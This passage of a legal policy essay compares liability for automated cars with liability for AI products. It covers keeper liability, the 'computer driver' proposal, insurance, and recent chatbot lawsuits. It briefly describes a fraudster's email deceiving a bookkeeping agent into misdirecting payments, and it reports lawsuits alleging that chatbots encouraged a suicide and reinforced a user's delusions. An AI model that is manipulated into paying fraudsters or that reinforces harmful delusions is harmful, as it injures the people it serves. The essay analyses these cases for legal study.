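The draft had its first reading on August 25. Xinhua's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026) does not list it among the bills for the legislature's November session, so it still appears to be awaiting a second reading.

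### Germany and the American states

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper liable for injuries and damage from the car's operation, whoever was at fault, except in cases of force majeure. The keeper is roughly the person who runs the car at his or her own expense. The keeper must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

Germany kept the car's keeper liable for crashes when it legalized automated driving in 2017 and driverless operation in defined areas in 2021. Legislators capped the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per crash where automation caused the harm, double the usual €5 million. At Level 3, the person who switches the system on still counts as the driver but may look away from the road if they stay ready to take over.

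Keeper liability undermines RAND's assumption that victims will turn to the manufacturer. A cyclist hit by a car in Germany does not need to, because she has the same claim against the car's keeper whether a person or a computer was driving. The keeper's insurer can try to recover from the manufacturer, but it has to show a defect. Automation could therefore almost eliminate driver fault in Germany while manufacturers paid for only a small part of the crashes.

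American states have mostly dealt with traffic offences. A 2017 Texas statute treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws. This rule is easy to apply to a robotaxi fleet but less clear for a private car, whose buyer may own the hardware and only license the software. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law with nobody driving. The notice gives the regulator that issues the company's permit a record of what its cars have done, though it is not an ordinary ticket. California also requires manufacturers to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

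Neither state's rule on traffic offences gives the cyclist an automatic claim for compensation. A notice sent to the manufacturer might help her as evidence, but she still has to prove negligence or a defect.

Congress has concentrated on safety regulation. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for automated cars but preserved injury claims under state law. A bill with the same name came before a House subcommittee in early 2026. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

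### Treating the software as a driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated cars, have proposed a way to avoid the proof problem while staying within American negligence law. A state would pass a statute recognizing a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. Because a computer cannot pay damages, the manufacturer would be liable for any breach.

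Suppose the Level 4 car runs a red light and hits the cyclist. In a product liability case, she would have to pay experts to prove a defect. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, she would only have to show that the light was red and that a careful human would have stopped. She wouldn't have to explain why the software failed to stop, just as she wouldn't have to explain why a human driver did. An ordinary injury lawyer could handle the case, and a claim too small to justify a product liability suit might become worth bringing.

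This is not strict liability, so if a child runs out from between parked cars and no careful driver could have stopped in time, the manufacturer is not liable for negligence. A victim who thinks better sensors should have prevented the crash would have to bring a product liability claim instead.

Manufacturers reasonably object that the rule gives them no credit for the crashes their cars avoid. Automated cars can make mistakes that a careful person would not make and still crash far less often overall, but a negligence trial covers one crash at a time. RAND wanted courts to count the avoided crashes. Human drivers get no such credit either, though. Someone with thirty years of clean driving who runs a red light and hits a cyclist still owes her for her injuries, and it is hard to see why she should recover less because a computer was driving. The better reply to manufacturers is that a safer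 fleet will face fewer of these claims.

Liability is harder to assign when a person and a computer share the driving, a problem the Chinese draft also has. A computer driver can hardly meet its duty of care by handing control to a person a second before impact. Britain's defined transition period, during which the car must keep driving safely, would fit well with that duty.

### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

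If legislators or courts move most of the cost of crashes to manufacturers, whether manufacturers should worry depends on both their share of the cost and the total, which Bryant Walker Smith compares to a slice and a pie. If their share doubled, for example, the total would have to fall by half for them to pay the same amount as before.

Call the manufacturer's old share of crash costs *a*, its new share *b*, and the proportion by which total crash costs fall *r*. Its bill rises when

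b × (1 − r) > a

Manufacturers could pay more for crashes even if automation greatly reduces the total cost to society. Suppose, for illustration, that crash costs fall by 82 percent while manufacturers' share of them rises from 5 percent to 90 percent. For every $100 of former costs, $18 would remain. Manufacturers would pay $16.20 of that, more than three times the $5 they paid before.

| Scenario | Total crash costs | Manufacturer's bill |
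|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, manufacturer bears 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Costs fall 82%, manufacturer bears 90% | 18 | 16.2 |
| Costs fall 82%, manufacturer bears 28% | 18 | 5 |
| Costs fall 94.4%, manufacturer bears 90% | 5.6 | 5 |
| Crashes fall 82% but each costs three times as much, manufacturer bears 90% | 54 | 48.6 |

So manufacturers could be right to expect to pay more even if total crash costs fall, as Smith predicts. With these shares, crash costs would have to fall by more than 94 percent before the manufacturer paid less than it did before.

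The manufacturer's extra costs of 11.2 aren't necessarily a reason to keep the cars off the market, because everyone else's costs fall from 95 to 1.8. If the manufacturer could add the 11.2 to the car's price, the rest of society would still be much better off. But some of the savings go to pedestrians, other drivers and their insurers, who aren't buying the car and won't help to pay for it.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, as Fortune reported in November 2026. This figure doesn't measure what the crashes cost or who was at fault. If another driver hits a Waymo from behind, the Waymo counts as being in a crash, although the company would probably owe nothing.

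Insurance claims are a closer measure of what a company might owe. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars. Putting 0.92 in the formula gives a bill of 7.2, still above 5. But this measure counts claims rather than dollars, and the table's last row shows why dollars matter. An injured person can often collect little more from a driver than the policy limit, while a large company can pay a whole judgment, including punitive damages like those the *Benavides* jury awarded. If each claim against a company costs several times as much, the manufacturer loses much of the financial gain from having fewer crashes.

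How the law divides liability matters less for robotaxis. Waymo develops the driving system, owns the cars and operates the service, although other companies build the vehicles. Whether the law holds the developer, the owner or the operator liable, liability mostly falls on the same company. Waymo has no private buyer to argue with over a software update, and it can include the expected cost of crashes in its fares, much as taxi companies with human drivers already have to do. RAND's worry about liability moving from one party to another applies much better to a carmaker selling automated cars to private owners.

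### Has fear of liability held the cars back?

There is little direct evidence that liability has held back self-driving cars. RAND's interviews recorded worry about it, but people can worry without changing their plans. In 2015 Volvo said it would accept full liability for crashes of its cars in autonomous mode. This committed Volvo to little at the time, since it had no such car on sale, but it is an odd promise from a company that regarded liability as the main obstacle.

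Britain is a limited test of whether clear liability rules bring automated cars onto the road. It decided in 2018 who would pay victims first, but more than seven years later it still had no list of vehicles covered by the rule. Simmons & Simmons attribute this largely to the lack of automated cars on British roads. A clear rule on compensation was evidently not enough, though Britain also lacked a working system for authorising the cars. In China, Level 3 cars reached public roads before the national legislature had begun to debate who is liable when they crash. American robotaxis are carrying passengers under product liability rules that were expected to deter them.

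In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, before any jury could act, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Expected lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but General Motors did not mention them as a reason.

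Liability could still be having a less visible effect on which systems carmakers sell. When a car with a Level 2 system crashes, the human driver can still be blamed, and a carmaker gives up much of that protection by selling a Level 3 system. Some companies may therefore be choosing to sell very capable driver assistance rather than modest automated driving. The Chinese figures are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with Level 3 being harder and more expensive to build, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell which explanation is correct.

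## Applying the argument to AI products

RAND's argument about cars, stated generally, is that responsibility for a system's errors moves from its user to its builder as the system takes over the user's decisions. If that is true, it should also apply to software that reads scans, advises investors or pays bills.

The argument suits cars unusually well because they have features that an AI product may lack entirely. A car is plainly a product, one person used to control it, and the harm from a crash is physical. Crash statistics show how well people drive, and most drivers have to carry insurance.

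### Authors who reason from cars

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, cited the RAND guide and treated driverless cars as the first test of liability for autonomous machines. Vladeck thinks ordinary product liability is enough when an accident can be traced to human error in design, manufacture or instructions. The hard cases are accidents that nobody can explain, which Vladeck concedes may never happen. In Vladeck's example, a car programmed to avoid hitting people above all else brakes gently and injures a pedestrian, when it could have braked hard or swerved into a wall. Vladeck would impose strict liability for such accidents, because the victim is blameless and the companies can spread the cost through their prices. Everyone who helped build the car would share that cost, even if nobody could show whose part had failed.

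In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues for less manufacturer liability. Abbott assumes that suppliers of autonomous machines already face strict liability, which discourages people from replacing dangerous humans with safer machines. Abbott therefore proposes that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, and that courts judge what the machine did rather than how engineers designed it. The assumption of strict liability overstates the law in states that follow the 1998 Restatement, where a design defect claim is already close to a negligence claim.

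Abbott's more original proposal is that courts should hold people to the machine's standard once machines are safer than people and practical to use. A doctor who misses a tumor that software would have caught could then be liable even though she did her best. Responsibility would move back to the human for not letting the machine decide.

Villasenor trusted courts to cope with driverless cars, and in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* he extended the case for product liability to AI in general.

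In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) raises the most serious objection to generalizing from cars. Selbst points out that most AI makes recommendations to a person who then decides. If a doctor relies on a tool when she discharges a patient, courts still ask whether she took reasonable care. Moving liability to the manufacturer would let professionals escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer".

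Selbst doubts, however, that negligence claims against users will compensate many victims. A driver can see a car drifting out of its lane, but a doctor can't easily see that software has misread a pattern too subtle for people to notice, and finding such patterns is the reason to use the software. If no careful doctor could have caught the error, the doctor who missed it wasn't negligent, and the patient may get nothing. The cyclist hit by a Level 4 car has the same problem. Selbst's description fits less of AI than it did in 2020, because software agents now carry out many tasks without waiting for a person to decide. The point about professional duties still holds.

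RAND's later work starts from general injury law rather than from cars. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) considered developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it. Deliberate misuse has little parallel in RAND's argument about cars, since few drivers hit people on purpose.

Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who has also written about automated cars, now lead the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for courts. The institute lists James Anderson, lead author of RAND's guide to automated cars, among the participants. They were still discussing a draft in June 2026, according to the project's meeting notice. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, which leaves out much of what an AI agent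 could do wrong.

### Is software a product?

Courts have traditionally excluded services, such as an accountant's advice, from product liability, and many have hesitated to apply it to anything intangible. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) thinks that AI should count as a product because it can harm people on a massive scale. Courts have stretched the law for new technology before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a court let an injured man sue a carmaker with whom he had no contract. But Sharkey prefers medicine to cars as a model for AI, both in this paper and in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). Regulators review a drug before sale, and later lawsuits reveal risks that the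 review missed.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability. Product liability depends on someone selling or distributing a product, so it would not cover harm from a model that a company uses only internally, or from one that a thief copies. Negligence covers both cases, and it allows courts to consider a model's benefits to people other than its buyers. RAND similarly asked courts to count the crashes that automation prevents in cars.

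The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses.

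These rules don't depend on how much control the user has given up, so they cover an ordinary program as well as an autonomous agent. Control matters mainly after the sale, because a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates remains liable for defects the updates introduce.

In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal law, based on product liability principles. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

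### Who is the driver?

An AI product often has no single person in the driver's position. One company trains the model, a second adds instructions, tools and spending limits, and a user gives it a task. An error may depend on all three. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that such systems entangle human and machine control so thoroughly that nobody can trace the result to its contributors. That seems too pessimistic, since records will often show who set or removed a spending limit. But the entanglement does mean that control rarely passes from one party to another in a single step, the way it does when a driver switches on a Level 4 system.

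Sharkey thinks courts can handle these supply chains. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could be liable for not warning about asbestos in parts that others added later. By analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that other people are adapting the model to make abusive images.

A plaintiff's choice of defendant is weak evidence of who had control. National Law Review describes a suit by a woman after a chatbot altered her photographs into sexually explicit images. She sued only the company behind the chatbot, although users had typed the requests. Those users bear some blame, but she may not know who they are, and the company probably has more money.

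California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with control more directly than the other new laws. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't move liability from users to developers, and any of these defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have applied to claims against careless users as well as developers. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs these claims.

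### Judging behavior that nobody wrote

A reasonable alternative design is harder to identify when a system has learned its behavior. An engineer can point to a better part for a faulty brake, but a model's mistake comes from a vast set of numbers that training adjusted automatically. An expert might say that more training examples would have prevented the mistake, but proving this could require training the model again, and the new version might make different mistakes.

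Plaintiffs will usually do better if they criticize the software around the model. A safeguard such as a spending cap or an age check is cheap to add and easy to explain to a jury. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made this kind of argument when they called for better driver monitoring.

Alternatively, a jury can infer a defect from the failure itself. Vladeck recounts that engineers never found a specific defect behind thousands of complaints that Toyotas had accelerated on their own, but an Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million over one crash. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence, so that when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family could take the case to a jury without expert evidence about how the chatbot was trained. Such inferences work well for outrageous behavior. They are less useful when a medical system makes a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because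 even a good system will sometimes do that.

The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence is adequate for AI harms and favors strict liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he notes that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not releasing the system doesn't count as one.

Comparing automated cars with human drivers could help manufacturers defend themselves. Selbst cites Geistfeld's proposal to treat an automated car as free of defects if data show it is at least twice as safe as human drivers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests easing liability for demonstrably safer technology, such as future automated cars, while tightening it for AI agents.

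For many AI products, it isn't clear what to measure. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of crashes per mile. Someone could count a bookkeeping agent's misdirected payments, but a companion chatbot might replace a friend, a therapist or nobody, so it isn't clear whom to compare it with.

A low average error rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose bookkeepers misdirect three payments in 10,000 and an AI agent misdirects one. Over a million payments, the agent makes 100 mistakes instead of 300. But a fraudster who finds an email that fools the agent can send it that same afternoon to every firm that uses the agent.

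### A payment that goes wrong

Suppose a small bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay a bakery's bills. A software company sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. A fraudster posing as the bakery's flour supplier emails new bank details. The agent accepts them and sends $40,000 of the bakery's money, which nobody can recover.

In one version, a bookkeeper must approve every payment, and she approves this one. The bakery can sue her firm for breach of contract and negligence. The bakery must show that a careful bookkeeper would have phoned the supplier to check the new details, and that the call would have exposed the fraud. It doesn't need to prove anything about the AI. If she approves 300 payments a day, her approval may be mostly a formality, and she would fit Elish's description of a human who takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

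In the other version, the agent pays without asking anyone. The firm is still at fault, because it agreed to handle the bakery's money with care, and using software doesn't cancel that agreement. Its mistake happened earlier, when it let an agent send $40,000 to a new account unchecked. The firm is more like a robotaxi company than a passenger in a Level 4 car. If it were like the passenger, it would be blameless, and the bakery would turn to the software company.

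| Defendant | Likely claim | With a human approving | With no human approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping firm | Breach of contract, negligence | Prove that a careful bookkeeper would have checked | Prove that letting the agent pay unchecked was careless |
| Software company | Negligence, product liability | Prove a duty to prevent purely financial loss, then carelessness or a defect | The same |
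| Model developer | Negligence, product liability | The same, and that the model contributed to the error | The same |

The bakery would probably lose against the software company and the developer in both versions, regardless of who had control, because it lost money but nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. American negligence law rarely makes anyone liable to a stranger for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan's example is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants who carelessly prepared an audit owed nothing to a lender who had relied on it. Product liability generally has a similar limit. If an agent had ordered the wrong dose of a drug and injured a patient, the patient would have a much better claim against the developer.

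Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be fraud, or another serious wrong, if a person did it. That duty would help people cheated by an agent. The bakery's agent was itself deceived, so the bakery would need Ramakrishnan's broader alternative, a duty based on what people clearly expect a safe model to do.

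After paying the bakery, the firm could try to recover the $40,000 from the software company under their contract. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees and the firm pays $1,200 a year, it would get back at most 3 percent. The firm, as the user, would be liable and bear nearly all of the cost, although the software made the decision.

### Chatbot lawsuits

In the best-known American lawsuits over AI, the user had not handed a task over to the AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the alleged defects lay in its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than in the ideas in its output. The case settled in January 2026 along with four related ones, so no jury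 decided it.

Ramakrishnan lists nine private suits against OpenAI from August to December 2025, seven of them filed on the same day. Several resemble *Garcia*, in which the user is the person the product allegedly harmed rather than a driver who handed over control. Families argue that the company designed the product dangerously or gave too little warning, as they might against the maker of a drug or a toy.

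One of the nine cases is closer to the cyclist's. A man killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Like the cyclist, she was harmed by a product that someone else was using. But the killing was her son's own act, so OpenAI can argue that he was the cause, whereas a Level 4 car that hits a cyclist is driving itself.

### When nobody has to carry insurance

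Compulsory insurance is a large part of why crash victims get paid. No general rule requires AI companies to carry liability insurance, so a person harmed by an AI product can win in court and still collect little.

Experts disagree about whether insurers will cover AI harms voluntarily. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are pulling back. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such fears are exaggerated. They argue that many existing policies already cover AI harms without mentioning them, and that dedicated policies could follow the growth of cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But insurers can end the implicit coverage by writing exclusions into new policies.

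Strict liability would make AI companies insurers of the people their products injure. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports this for physical harm if the company can prevent the harm most cheaply, consumers don't respond to the risk, and the losses are isolated enough to insure. Health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have little financial reason to avoid them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that strict liability would duplicate coverage that people already have. They would pay to cover the same broken leg twice, through their health insurance and through the price of the product. The rule would leave consumers worse off unless it made the products safer by enough to justify the extra cost.

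Neither approach would cope with a catastrophe because, as Weil points out, the damage could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits: compensation funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault, and immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule can work for all of AI. They would use negligence for some harms and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others.

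RAND's final worry was that fear of liability would delay safer cars. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, worries that AI developers may avoid investigating their models' risks because their findings could become evidence against them. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers are looking for these risks, so that the checking doesn't depend on lawsuits brought after someone has been hurt.
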